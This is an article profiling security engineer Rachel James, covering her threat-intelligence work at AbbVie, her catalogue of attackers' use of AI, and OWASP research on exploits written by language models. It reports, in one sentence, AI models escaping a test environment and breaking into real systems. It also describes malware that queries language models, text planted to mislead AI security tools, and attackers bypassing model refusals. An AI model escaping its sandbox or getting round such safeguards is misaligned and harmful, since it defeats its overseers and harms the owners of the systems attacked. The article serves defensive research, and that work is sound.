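# Rachel James: threat intelligence at AbbVie and work for the OWASP GenAI Security Project

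## Her career and her work at AbbVie

Rachel C. James is a security engineer who works on artificial intelligence and threat intelligence at AbbVie, a global drug company, and volunteers in the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Analysts in cyber threat intelligence collect and study evidence about attackers, their aims and their methods so that defenders can act on it. An analyst might learn that a criminal group has begun to break into hospitals through a flaw in one remote-access product, and advise an employer to fix that product first. Analysts call the people or groups who carry out or attempt such attacks "threat actors".

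Her public work since 2024 mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on large amounts of text to produce text or code. Defenders can use these models to read reports and sort alerts, while attackers can use them to write malicious code or deceptive messages. Software built on LLMs also has its own weaknesses.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project deals with those weaknesses. The OWASP Foundation publishes free guidance on software security, and the project grew out of a ranked list of risks, the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications. In O'Reilly's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the list's originator recounts collecting research papers in the spring of 2023, summarising them with ChatGPT, and asking it for a draft in the format of OWASP's older list for web applications. The draft then went to Jeff Williams, a founder of OWASP. The project has since grown to more than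 600 contributors in 18 countries, according to IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack*.

### The documented career

Little public information exists about James's career, and most of it comes from organisations she works for or with. The Org's *Rachel James Cissp, Cisa*, a business-directory profile, lists her earlier jobs. OWASP's *Research Initiative* (2024) describes her volunteer work, as does OWASP's *Rachel James*, a biography online in 2026 that is also the main source for her newest roles. Health-ISAC (2024), an association whose member health companies warn one another of security threats, announced an award to her. The fullest account in her own words is *Rachel James, AbbVie* (Daws, 2025), an interview for the trade publication AI News.

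| Date | Position or event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2023, years unknown | Security incident response manager at Cambia Health Solutions; executive director of cyber threat intelligence at the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association | The Org |
| From April 2023 | Associate director of cyber threat intelligence for North America at Novartis | The Org |
| By June 2024 | OWASP core team member and co-lead of a research initiative | OWASP |
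| By December 2024 | Principal AI ML Threat Intelligence Engineer at AbbVie; winner of the Steve Katz Hero Award | Health-ISAC |
| August 2025 | Same title at AbbVie | Daws |
| September 2025 | Announced speaker at AI & Big Data Expo Europe, Amsterdam | Daws |
| 2026 | Chair of AbbVie's Enterprise AI Governance Committee, author of its Agentic Controls Framework, adjunct researcher at RAND | OWASP |

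Rachel James is a common name, and the profile on The Org omits AbbVie, so other evidence is needed to link the earlier jobs to the same person. Two versions of a Health-ISAC award notice together connect the Novartis manager with the AbbVie engineer. The first, *Rachel James received the cybersecurity threat sharing award* (2024), credited the winner with experience at Novartis and Blue Cross Blue Shield and named her as the lead of OWASP's entry on prompt injection. A day later, Health-ISAC's *UPDATE* (2024) removed the two earlier employers and added her AbbVie title, without giving a reason. The Org profile also lists membership of Health-ISAC's Threat Intelligence Committee, and Health-ISAC's *An Industry-Tuned Threat Intelligence Platform to Defend Healthcare Organizations from Cyber Threats* quotes a Rachel James as a member of that committee.

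The match is therefore strong, but the profile is the only source for some details, including her job at Cambia, her education in cyber crime forensics at Utica University (listed without a degree or year), and three professional certificates. One of these, the OSCP, tests practical skill at breaking into systems. She must have moved to AbbVie between April 2023 and December 2024, but the exact date is not public.

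According to her OWASP biography, James was building "anomaly detection and beaconing models" before AI security engineer was a recognised job title. Beaconing is when malicious software contacts its operator's server at intervals for instructions. A single contact looks like ordinary web traffic, but a small message sent to the same unfamiliar address every ten minutes through the night is suspicious. Anomaly detection is a broader method in which a model learns what normal network activity looks like and flags departures from it. Attackers respond by varying the intervals and imitating legitimate traffic, so defenders look for several signs at once. A talk in the programme of the security conference OrangeCon describes a recent system that combines beaconing patterns over time with the technical fingerprints of encrypted connections and other unusual features of web requests. The only public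 record of James's own models is the biography, which gives no employer, date or result for them.

Her work for the health sector is easier to confirm. Health-ISAC has given an award to one person a year since 2021, and in 2024 it cited her chairing of several working groups, a workshop on AI that she led at its autumn summit, and a collection of templates and advice called CTI in a Box. The public paper accompanying the collection, *Guidance for CTI in a Box* (James, King and colleagues, 2024), reports a survey of Health-ISAC's members about their threat-intelligence programmes and offers advice on the weak points. It lists eighteen authors, with James and John King as the working group's chairs, so one cannot attribute any particular passage to her. It is still the best public evidence of how she and her peers think a threat-intelligence team should work.

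The other entries call for more caution. Daws announced her Amsterdam talk, "From Principle to Practice – Embedding AI Ethics at Scale", for the second day of a conference listed on data.europa.eu for 24 and 25 September 2025. Her announcement is the only public evidence of the talk, and there is no published text or recording of what she argued.

The RAND role also has a single source. OWASP describes an adjunct position at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which she studies AI testing, the hostile use of AI, and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it, with permission, to find its weaknesses). No RAND publication under her name has been found. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in May 2026, is close to these interests, but she is not among its ten authors.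 Adjunct researchers often advise on or review work without being named as authors, so this does not count against the biography, but her contribution at RAND is unknown. The biography's praise ("pioneering", "a career built at the frontier") carries less weight because it appears on the website of a project she helps to lead.

### Language models in AbbVie's threat intelligence

AbbVie's job advertisements give some idea of the setting in which James works, though not of her own duties. *Principal Threat Intelligence Engineer (Remote)*, an expired advertisement for a post with a title close to hers, describes a team called Research, Active Measures & Emerging Technologies. Its members experiment with AI for security, monitor the dark web (sites reachable only through anonymising software), study the servers that attackers use, and represent AbbVie in bodies such as OWASP and Health-ISAC.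 Health-ISAC (2024) listed the team's director, Tarik Rahmanovic, among its re-elected board members. It is not public whether James belongs to this team.

In the interview, James told Daws that besides the AI features that vendors build into their products, AbbVie applies language models to its "detections, observations, correlations and associated rules". A detection rule is a stored condition that raises an alert when activity on a computer or network meets it, for instance when a word-processing document starts a program that downloads files. A large company accumulates many rules from vendors, outside feeds and its own analysts, written in different styles and query languages. Some rules detect the same behaviour, so someone has to read duplicate alerts, while other behaviour isn't covered by any rule.

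James said the analysis was meant to find similarity, duplication and gaps. A language model suits the task because two rules can describe the same behaviour in almost entirely different words, and an ordinary text search would miss the overlap. She did not explain the method. A team could ask a model to summarise each rule and then compare the summaries, or turn each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measure the distance between the lists. Her account is hard to assess without knowing the method, because these two approaches fail in different ways.

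AbbVie also uses language models to prepare threat intelligence. Much of what defenders know about attackers is written in prose, such as blog posts, advisories and vendor reports, which software cannot easily search or compare. The models convert this prose into STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard data format for describing threats. A STIX file contains objects of fixed types, such as a threat actor, a piece of malware or a method of attack, and relationship objects that show how these are connected. The STIX data goes into OpenCTI, an open-source platform that stores the objects as a network, so an analyst can start from one attacker and follow the links to its tools and targets.

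Platforms of this kind are common in the sector. James and colleagues found that 62.5% of the organisations in their survey had one, but warned that some of these products lack features for adding context to raw data, and that others only pass technical indicators, such as suspicious addresses, to the alerting system without keeping a usable library. The survey was small (its percentages all fit a sample of 32 organisations), so the figures are rough.

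An invented example shows how the pieces could fit together. Suppose that a security company publishes this sentence: "Copper Wren sends hospitals fake invoices that install PaperLatch, which creates a scheduled task to survive a restart." From it, a language model would produce the following STIX objects:

- a threat actor, Copper Wren;
- a piece of malware, PaperLatch;
- two attack patterns, the fake invoice and the scheduled task;
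- an identity, standing for hospitals as a class of victim.

Relationship objects then record that Copper Wren uses the fake invoice and PaperLatch, that it targets hospitals, and that PaperLatch uses the scheduled task. The attack patterns can also carry reference numbers from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' tactics and techniques, so the report and the company's rules can use the same terms. Suppose the company has two rules for programs hidden in emailed invoices and none for scheduled tasks. The comparison would mark the two invoice rules as probable duplicates and the scheduled task as a gap. An analyst would then write a rule that raises an alert when a program that arrived by email creates a scheduled task.

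In August 2025, AbbVie was still planning the last of these steps. James said that the team already compared its rules and was looking to add threat intelligence to the comparison "in our next phase". A longer-term aim was to use language models to connect the same intelligence with vulnerability management and supplier risks. James has not said publicly how far the company has got since.

Even if the chain were complete, comparing rules could show only that a rule for scheduled tasks exists, not that it works. The computers may not record the events the rule depends on, or someone may have switched the rule off after too many false alarms. To find out, a team has to imitate the attack and check whether the alert arrives.

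### Two cycles compared

James gave Daws a more general reason to expect AI to suit her field. She said she had noticed years earlier that the threat-intelligence cycle is "almost identical" to the data-science cycle behind machine-learning systems. She did not set out the comparison, so it is reconstructed below. The intelligence stages follow James and colleagues, including a processing stage from one of the assessment tools they recommend. The data-science stages follow CRISP-DM, a widely used standard for data-mining projects.

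| Intelligence cycle | Data-science cycle | Common task |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and direction | Business understanding | Settle what the organisation needs to know |
| Collection | Data understanding | Gather material and judge its quality |
| Processing | Data preparation | Clean the material and give it a structure |
| Analysis | Modelling | Find patterns and draw conclusions |
| No separate stage | Evaluation | Test the result before anyone relies on it |
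| Dissemination | Deployment | Put the result in the hands of its users |
| Feedback | Monitoring, as part of deployment | Learn from use and start again |

The resemblance is closest in the middle rows. Turning reports into STIX is a form of data preparation, and a team that already collects and labels evidence about attackers has done much of the work that a machine-learning project requires. *Towards an AI-Enhanced Cyber Threat Intelligence Processing Pipeline* (Alevizos and Dekker, 2024) also treats threat intelligence as a pipeline that AI can improve.

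"Almost identical" nevertheless overstates the similarity, most obviously in evaluation. A data scientist usually keeps back some cases with known answers and checks the model against them before release. Intelligence analysts seldom have such cases. If they judge that a group is likely to attack hospitals next spring, nobody can check the judgement until then, and if no attack comes, the warning may have prevented it. Measurement is also uncommon in the field. In the survey by James and colleagues, only 18.75% of organisations used performance indicators to track their threat-intelligence teams.

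Intelligence analysis and machine learning also tend to use different kinds of questions. James and colleagues advise analysts not to frame an intelligence requirement as a yes-or-no question, such as "Has the print server been accessed by Siberian IP addresses?" They prefer open questions that lead to a decision, such as which methods of attack on the health sector have become more popular in the past year. Many machine-learning models only answer narrow yes-or-no questions, which they do very quickly. Someone has to break the open question into narrow ones and then judge whether the results answer the original question, and the data-science cycle offers little help with that judgement. Language models reduce this mismatch because they accept open questions, but their answers are harder to score.

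Another difference is that attackers read published reports about themselves, change their tools in response and sometimes plant false clues. Data scientists who work on fraud or spam face the same problem, but most others do not. A model trained on last year's attacks can go out of date because its success leads attackers to change their methods.

None of this refutes James's practical point that the two professions can borrow each other's tools and habits. But it does weaken her conclusion from the parallel, that defenders have "a unique chance" to benefit from shared intelligence and AI because of the data available to them. Defenders can pool records from many companies, and an attacker has no obvious equivalent. But they have this advantage only if they share, and only half of the organisations in the 2024 survey shared intelligence with outside stakeholders or with associations like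 Health-ISAC. Fewer than a third had involved their lawyers, which James and colleagues suggest may be one reason more organisations didn't share.

### Trade-offs and governance

James also warned business leaders of three trade-offs, which Daws paraphrases: generative AI is creative but unpredictable; its users lose sight of how it reaches its conclusions, especially as models grow more complex; and hype makes it easy to overestimate a project's benefits or underestimate the effort. These warnings are familiar and few people in the field would dispute them, but they are more informative when applied to AbbVie's own uses.

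Unpredictability matters when a model compares detection rules, because one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. If the model reports a gap that does not exist, an analyst loses an hour. If it wrongly labels two rules as duplicates and someone deletes one, the company stops detecting a kind of attack and gets no sign that anything has changed. A sensible team would let the model propose deletions but never carry them out. James did not tell Daws whether people at AbbVie review the output.

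Lost transparency matters less for some of this work, because an analyst can check a result without understanding the model. Anyone can compare the STIX objects for Copper Wren with the original sentence. A finding of "no gaps" is harder to check because there is no sentence to compare it with, so the analyst can only repeat the search by other means.

The warning about returns also applies to AbbVie's programme. Neither James nor Daws gives any performance figures, such as the number of rules compared, duplicates removed or gaps confirmed, the error rate, or the hours saved. A company has good reasons to keep some of this from attackers, and Daws was writing a short profile that also advertised the conference where James was due to speak. But the interview establishes only that AbbVie used language models in these ways, not that they improved its security. James and colleagues advise threat-intelligence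 teams to win over executives with measurable results, such as shorter response times. Similar figures from AbbVie would settle much of the question.

Her list leaves out deliberate attacks on the AI systems themselves. She referred Daws's readers to the OWASP Top 10 for those, and she leads its entry on prompt injection. Prompt injection is a practical danger for AbbVie because attackers may have written some of the dark web text that a model reads.

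By 2026 James apparently had a formal role in deciding how AbbVie handles such risks. Her OWASP biography says she chairs the company's Enterprise AI Governance Committee and wrote its Agentic Controls Framework, which "governs all AI deployments across the organisation". The framework's title suggests a narrower focus on AI agents, which are language models with tools and permission to take several steps towards a goal on their own. Agents make every trade-off above more consequential, because they can act on a mistaken conclusion before anyone has read it.

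AbbVie does not appear to have published the framework, and the OWASP biography is the only public source that mentions it. Its contents, its date and how AbbVie enforces it are unknown. The nearest public evidence is in two AbbVie job advertisements. *Senior Engineer, Applied AI & Engineering Platforms* refers to high and low tiers of AI risk, and the engineer would define what agents may access and decide by themselves, and what requires human approval. *Principal Agentic AI Security Engineer* is for someone who would build agents that detect, investigate and respond to attacks autonomously, and write technical guidance and policy for securing such systems. Both advertisements fit a company with rules for agents, but neither names James's framework, and the tiers may come from a different policy.

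## Her public catalogue of attackers' use of AI

James told Daws that she specialises in researching threat actors' "interest, use, and development of AI". She draws on open sources and her own automated collection from the dark web, and shares her findings on GitHub. The main result is a free catalogue, *Threat-Actors-use-of-Artifical-Intelligence* (the misspelling is in the title), published under the username cybershujin.

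Two sources connect the pseudonym with her. Daws calls the cybershujin account hers. *Adversary AI Threat Intelligence Content Added to the Tidal Cyber Knowledge Base* (Small, 2024), a post for a security company, credits Rachel James with a project repository that has a slightly different title but the same method.

The catalogue seems to have grown out of a request at work. *AI and CTI (Cyber Threat Intelligence) research projecct* is an undated, unsigned post on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, an online school for machine learning. The writer, a threat-intelligence professional, says a chief information security officer (the executive in charge of a company's security) had asked for an in-house expert on AI, and the writer was trying to become one. The writer had started the catalogue as part of that work and asked readers to point out anything missing or unclear.

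The evidence that James wrote the post is that it links to the cybershujin account's main catalogue and its companion page on "dark LLMs", which are models that criminals build or adapt for their own purposes. The post is undated, so it is unclear whether the request came from Novartis, AbbVie or another employer.

### What counts as a case

According to a summary on the index site SourcePulse, cybershujin starts from public reports, mostly by security companies. A case qualifies only if a report confirms that a threat actor used AI, not if a researcher has only found that AI could help with an attack. AI-assisted fraud also qualifies, according to *Threat Actors' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a listing on a teaching-materials site of what appears to be the same project.

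The catalogue leaves out attacks on AI systems and refers readers elsewhere for them. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a classification of AI threats by the security company Sophos, also separates malicious use of AI from malicious targeting of it. For example, a gang is using AI when it has a chatbot write a fake invoice, but it is attacking AI if it hides instructions in the invoice to mislead the victim's AI assistant, and the victim then needs a different defence.

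Misinformation campaigns that use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) are also outside the catalogue's scope, but this boundary is less clear because SourcePulse mentions material on deepfakes in influence operations.

James then gives each case two kinds of label. The MITRE ATT&CK labels describe what the attacker did, such as sending a deceptive email or copying files, whether or not AI helped. ATT&CK has an entry for AI, *T1588.007*, but it covers obtaining AI tools for almost any purpose, from studying a target to writing malicious code. The other labels record more specifically what the attacker used a language model for.

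These more specific categories come from Microsoft. Small says so, and the names in SourcePulse's summary match those in Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*. Microsoft released it in February 2024 after a joint investigation with OpenAI. It profiled five state-linked groups that had used language models and listed nine categories of use.

| Microsoft's category | What the attacker uses a language model for | Example from the five profiles |
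|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering information on technologies and possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard (Russia) studied satellite and radar technology |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving short programs | Forest Blizzard sought help with basic file handling |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools, including malware | None with this label |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and writing messages to win a target's trust | Emerald Sleet (North Korea) drafted text for likely use in deceptive emails |
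| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding software flaws | Emerald Sleet asked about a publicly known flaw |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Preparing the code that an attack delivers | None with this label |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity look normal | Crimson Sandstorm (Iran) sought help with avoiding detection |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around access controls | None with this label |
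| LLM-advised resource development | Adapting tools and planning operations | None with this label |

Four categories have no example, partly because Microsoft also drew on "other potential misuse of AI" when it made the list. The profiles also contain two labels that the list omits, one for technical translation and one for commands used after a break-in. The scheme was therefore provisional and partly hypothetical, but this does little harm in James's catalogue as long as only confirmed cases go into the categories.

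Readers who take every entry in the catalogue to be an AI-powered attack will overestimate the danger. Microsoft found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored, and no particularly novel methods. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites were a confirmed case of a threat actor using AI, but they may never have contributed to an attack.

Small's figures are easy to misread in a similar way. Tidal Cyber used the catalogue to add several groups to its knowledge base and update others. The knowledge base then linked ten AI-using groups to 277 techniques, but that number appears to include every technique on record for those groups, whether or not it involved AI.

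### Sorting an attack from a demonstration

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes five pieces of malware with AI features. Google marks each as experimental or seen in operations, which makes them a convenient test of James's rule. The sorting below illustrates the rule and does not reproduce her entries.

PROMPTSTEAL is spyware that APT28, also called Forest Blizzard, used against Ukraine. While it runs, it gets commands from a language model for collecting documents and system information, then sends the collected data to the attackers. Google had not previously seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The case qualifies for the catalogue because a known threat actor used the tool against real targets. Its ATT&CK labels would include discovery, collection and exfiltration (taking data out of a network).

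Scripting is the closest of Microsoft's categories, but it fits PROMPTSTEAL badly because the malware itself sends the request during the attack, whereas in the 2024 profiles a person asked a chatbot for help with a script. Putting both in that category would hide the main change between the two reports.

PROMPTLOCK is ransomware, a type of malware that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. It too uses a language model to write code as it runs, and it can search, steal and encrypt files on Windows and Linux. But Google identifies it as a proof of concept, a program written to show that a technique is possible, and reports no attacks that used it. James's rule would exclude it until there was evidence that a threat actor had used it.

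PROMPTFLUX is malware designed to have Google's Gemini model keep rewriting the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. It was unfinished when Google found it and could not compromise a victim's device. Google could not link it to a particular group, although its file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use.

The lack of a victim should not exclude PROMPTFLUX, since Forest Blizzard's satellite questions had no known victim either. Under the rule, a case counts if a threat actor used AI, but the evidence about PROMPTFLUX's author is circumstantial. A catalogue could list such cases with a confidence rating.

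FRUITSHELL, which Google did see in operations, contains text meant to mislead AI-based security tools, so it attacks an AI system during an ordinary intrusion. Strictly, it belongs in one of the other repositories, but a company's defenders would still want to find it alongside PROMPTSTEAL because they may have to deal with both in the same week.

### What the rule misses

The rule is useful because many people have reasons to exaggerate. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, and criminals boast. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum users who claim to have built malware with AI, and notes that many such claims lack validation. The rule also discourages inferring AI use from trends alone. A rise in phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) does not prove that the senders used AI. The catalogue acknowledges this, according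 to SourcePulse's summary.

But "confirmed" often means that one company has reported something from records outsiders cannot inspect, so the rule is better at removing speculation than at catching a company's mistakes.

The catalogue also omits attacks that the companies cannot see. Microsoft and OpenAI could study attackers who used OpenAI's services, and Google can study those who use Gemini, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no account for these companies to find. Readers therefore cannot tell from a count of entries how common AI is among attackers, or which countries' groups use it most. AI companies have begun to classify their own cases in a similar way, as Guru, Moix and Klein did in *Mapping AI-Powered Cyberattacks to the MITRE ATT&CK Framework* after a year of investigations at Anthropic. Adding such work would widen the catalogue's coverage,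 but attackers who avoid commercial services would still be missing.

The catalogue can also lag behind attacks, because a report may appear months after an attack and someone then has to add it. SourcePulse listed the catalogue's last change as four months old in an undated summary, so it is unclear when James last updated it or whether it covers the cases that Google reported in 2026.

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that criminals had prepared an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The flaw let an intruder with a valid password get past the second login check in a popular administration tool. The criminals planned to attack many targets at once. Google helped the maker deal with the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attacks.

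Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not believe the model was Gemini. It inferred this largely from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The code is stronger evidence that AI helped write the exploit than that it helped find the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model for the code. Google adds that the flaw was a logical error of a kind that language models spot better than conventional scanning tools do. Skilled people find such errors too. A careful entry would treat AI's help with the writing as well supported and its help with the discovery as probable.

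The same report shows that attackers' use of AI had changed considerably since Microsoft's categories appeared. Google described attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use, including agents that carried out several stages of an operation with little supervision. Research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses, as they are for ordinary users.

### Evidence from attackers' own files

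Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, found a way to see some of the activity that AI companies miss. In August 2026 it published a study of files that attackers had left behind, including logs of their exchanges with AI models and standing instructions for AI agents. Its *Beers with Talos Podcast* calls these files "an entirely new source of threat intelligence". They can show what an attacker did with several companies' models and with models that have no safeguards. In one case, an attacker met resistance from a commercial model and switched to an unrestricted one. The commercial provider would not have seen the work after the switch, but Talos could follow it.

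Talos found people using AI to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and search for flaws. Models refused some requests, but safeguards gave little protection overall. The results depended largely on the attackers' existing skill. Novices could produce working tools but struggled to repair or improve them, while experts built much more capable systems. This qualifies the common claim that AI lets anyone become a serious attacker.

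The method works best on attackers who fail to protect their files, so it probably underrepresents careful ones, who may gain the most from AI.

Even direct evidence of this kind may explain only part of an attack. One person in the study ran a network that secretly used other people's computers to generate cryptocurrency, with up to 582 machines connected at once. This person used AI heavily to manage servers, but the recovered conversations do not show that AI helped to build or spread the mining software. Under James's rule, the person would qualify as a threat actor who used AI, but it would be a mistake to label the mining itself as AI-assisted.

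Talos could not establish whether some of the people who searched for flaws were attackers. Companies pay outsiders to test their systems, and criminals can pretend to be doing such work. One person had a detailed list of permitted targets and payments, and Talos judged the work apparently legitimate. Other cases contained signs of both authorised testing and intrusion. The catalogue covers only threat actors, so these cases would have to be left out until someone established who the people were and what permission they had.

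Talos also mentions an incident, disclosed by Hugging Face and OpenAI, that does not fit the catalogue's categories. During an authorised test with relaxed safeguards, AI models escaped their closed environment, found real flaws and broke into working systems. No threat actor directed the intrusion, so a rule that admits only threat actors' use of AI would exclude it, along with any later case in which an agent breaks into a system without a human attacker.

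## The OWASP research on exploits written by language models

James's research at OWASP began with what language models can do, particularly whether they can write a working exploit (code or a sequence of actions that takes advantage of a software flaw), whereas her catalogue records what attackers have already done with AI. OWASP announced the research initiative on 10 June 2024, with James and Bryan Nakayama as leaders. James was already on the core team behind the Top 10 list. Nakayama analyses threat actors at the health insurer UnitedHealth Group, according to OWASP's *AI Threat Intelligence*.

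The announcement complained of a lack of usable data on how attackers employ different models to produce exploits, and on how defenders might notice the results. It set three questions:

- Do models, including those without safeguards, differ in the exploits they produce, and can an analyst tell from an exploit which model wrote it?
- Do security products detect these exploits on delivery?
- How does the wording of a request affect the result, and could monitoring tools use the wording to recognise misuse?

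These are questions a threat-intelligence analyst would ask. If one model's exploits had a recognisable style, an investigator could use it as a clue, as Google did with the criminals' zero-day exploit in 2026. OWASP hoped to use the answers in the Top 10 and in advice for people who examine malware and compromised computers.

OWASP partnered with the University of Illinois, where Daniel Kang, an assistant professor of computer science, had co-written several studies of AI agents that attack software. The initiative planned to use his group's research and code.

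### The Illinois experiments

The most important of these studies was *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that a system's owner has not yet fixed. Owners often delay, and in the meantime attackers can use the public description to work out where to look.

Fang and colleagues collected 15 flaws in websites, Python packages and software for running programs in isolation. Fourteen came from CVE, a public register of known flaws, and one from an academic paper. They wrote a simple 91-line agent that gave a language model a web browser, a command line, web search and tools for editing and running code. The model took an action, read the result and chose the next action. They tried ten models and counted a flaw as exploited if at least one of five attempts worked. They checked the outcomes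 by hand on copies of the software that had no real users.

When given the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%), although only 40% of its attempts succeeded. The other nine models exploited none. Two widely used scanning tools also exploited none, but the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, so that comparison is less informative.

Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%). It identified the correct flaw in five cases but failed to exploit four of them.

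GPT-4 exploited nine of the eleven flaws that became public after its training data ended, so memory of that data does not explain its high score. But the agent could search the web, and other people's write-ups may have helped it exploit some of them.

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024) returned to the harder condition in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, withholding the descriptions of 14 recent website flaws and making sure the agents did not search for them online. A planning agent explored each site, and a manager then chose among six agents, most of them specialists in one kind of attack or tool. The team exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, about twice as many as a single GPT-4 agent, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. When the researchers removed the planning structure and launched specialists at random, the five-attempt rate fell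 to a sixth.

The study's title overstates the result, because all 14 flaws had entries in the public register and were unknown only to the agents. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on automated security testing, makes the same objection to the term "zero-day". It also cites an earlier version of the study, which had a success rate of 53% on 15 flaws.

### Five tasks on a practice application

OWASP published its first report, *LLM Exploit Generation v1.0*, on 26 February 2025. According to OWASP (2025), the team gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude five hacking tasks in Juice Shop, a deliberately flawed imitation online shop that OWASP maintains for hacking practice. The team also tried DeepSeek models on its own computers, but they failed the preliminary tasks.

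The team used Cybench as a benchmark. It is a set of 40 professional-level exercises from four hacking competitions, in which the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". The exercises do not come from Juice Shop, so the team presumably borrowed Cybench's way of setting and scoring tasks. OWASP's summary omits the scores for the five tasks and the version of Claude, so it does not show which of the two commercial models did better.

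Even with the scores, five tasks would be too few to rank the models. If a model solved three of five tasks drawn at random from a larger collection, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole collection would run from about 15% to 95%. The number of attempts also matters, since GPT-4's success rate in the Illinois study more than doubled when it had five tries instead of one. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, also used Juice Shop, but with samples of 100 runs.

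Juice Shop is also famous, and more runs would not fix that problem. Students and teachers have published solutions to its exercises for years, and a language model was probably trained on many of them. When a model succeeds, it may therefore be recalling a solution and applying it. That ability is useful to an attacker, but it is different from working out how to attack an unfamiliar shop. One remedy is to rewrite the application so that it looks new but keeps the flaw, and then see whether the score drops.

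Using Juice Shop also departed from the 2024 plan, which was to give models security advisories about real products and compare the exploits they wrote. A practice application is safer and easier to share, and anyone can repeat the test. But it does not reproduce the situation that worries a company's defenders most, in which attackers have an exploit within a day of a supplier announcing a flaw.

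A small study can show that a model is able to complete a task, because one verified success is enough to prove it. A failure may only mean that the testers gave up early or set the model up badly. This matters for the DeepSeek result because the full version of DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for most private computers, and OWASP's summary does not specify which version the team ran.

Forescout, a security company, saw similar failures when it tested more than 50 models on four tasks between February and April 2025. All 16 open-source models did poorly, which was reassuring for defenders because people can run these models privately, where AI companies cannot monitor them. However, the tests covered the models of early 2025 and are weak evidence about those available now.

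### Human guidance and autonomous agents

The second report, *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0*, came out in September or October 2026. It was online by 1 November, and it sits above a standard for AI agents dated 1 September (OWASP, 2026) in OWASP's *Resources Library*, which appears to list the newest items first.

In this study the team compared attacks by human-guided models with attacks by autonomous agents. OWASP's *Whitepapers/Guides* describes the targets as "live", which probably means running systems that the team had permission to attack. The team looked at success, human effort, cost, the models' safeguards and practical limitations, but OWASP's summary gives no figures for any of these.

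Its main finding is that both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needs but neither removed it, which agrees with the Talos study of attackers' own files. The finding has no numbers, though, so it could describe anything from a tool that saves an expert an hour to one that lets a beginner do nine-tenths of an expert's work.

Fang and colleagues' figures show why success, effort and cost have to be measured together. An average attempt cost $3.52 in model fees. At a 40% success rate, that came to $8.80 per successful exploit, against their rough estimate of $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. If a person paid $50 an hour guided each attempt for five minutes, each attempt would cost $4.17 more, and the success rate would have to rise from 40% to about 87% to keep the cost per exploit the same.

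The OWASP team found that autonomous agents often produced noisy, repetitive activity, whereas human-guided attacks could be quieter. Noise here means traces such as hundreds of failed requests in a server's records. Zhu and colleagues recorded a small example in which their agent for database attacks tried the same login page and failed in each of three runs, where a person would probably have moved on after the first.

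This is the most useful result in the summary for defenders, because a rule that counts failed requests may catch an error-prone agent whatever exploit it is trying. Defenders would be unwise to rely on such a rule for long, since developers of better agents have good reason to cut wasted steps, which also cost money.

The two studies answered parts of the questions that James and Nakayama started with:

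| Question in June 2024 | What OWASP reported | Missing from OWASP's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Do models differ? | Local DeepSeek models failed preliminary tasks; the team tested GPT-4o and Claude on five further tasks | Scores, and whether an exploit reveals which model wrote it |
| Can defenders detect the exploits? | Autonomous agents were often noisy; human-guided attacks could be quieter | Whether security products recognise the exploits on delivery |
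| How does wording matter? | The second study examined safeguards and human guidance | Which wordings change the result or indicate misuse |

The detection result concerns an agent's search for a way in, so it doesn't settle the 2024 question, which was about the exploit itself. An agent may generate a lot of detectable activity while searching and then deliver an exploit that no security product recognises.

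### Comparison with larger tests

Much larger tests appeared between the two OWASP reports. On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations in April so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

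The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

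This appears to reverse the Illinois result of 2024, when GPT-4 could exploit most flaws from a description but seldom without one. Part of the change comes from better models and part from easier access to the target's code. The Illinois agents probed running software, mostly from the outside, while much of Epoch AI's evidence on discovery concerns models that read source code.

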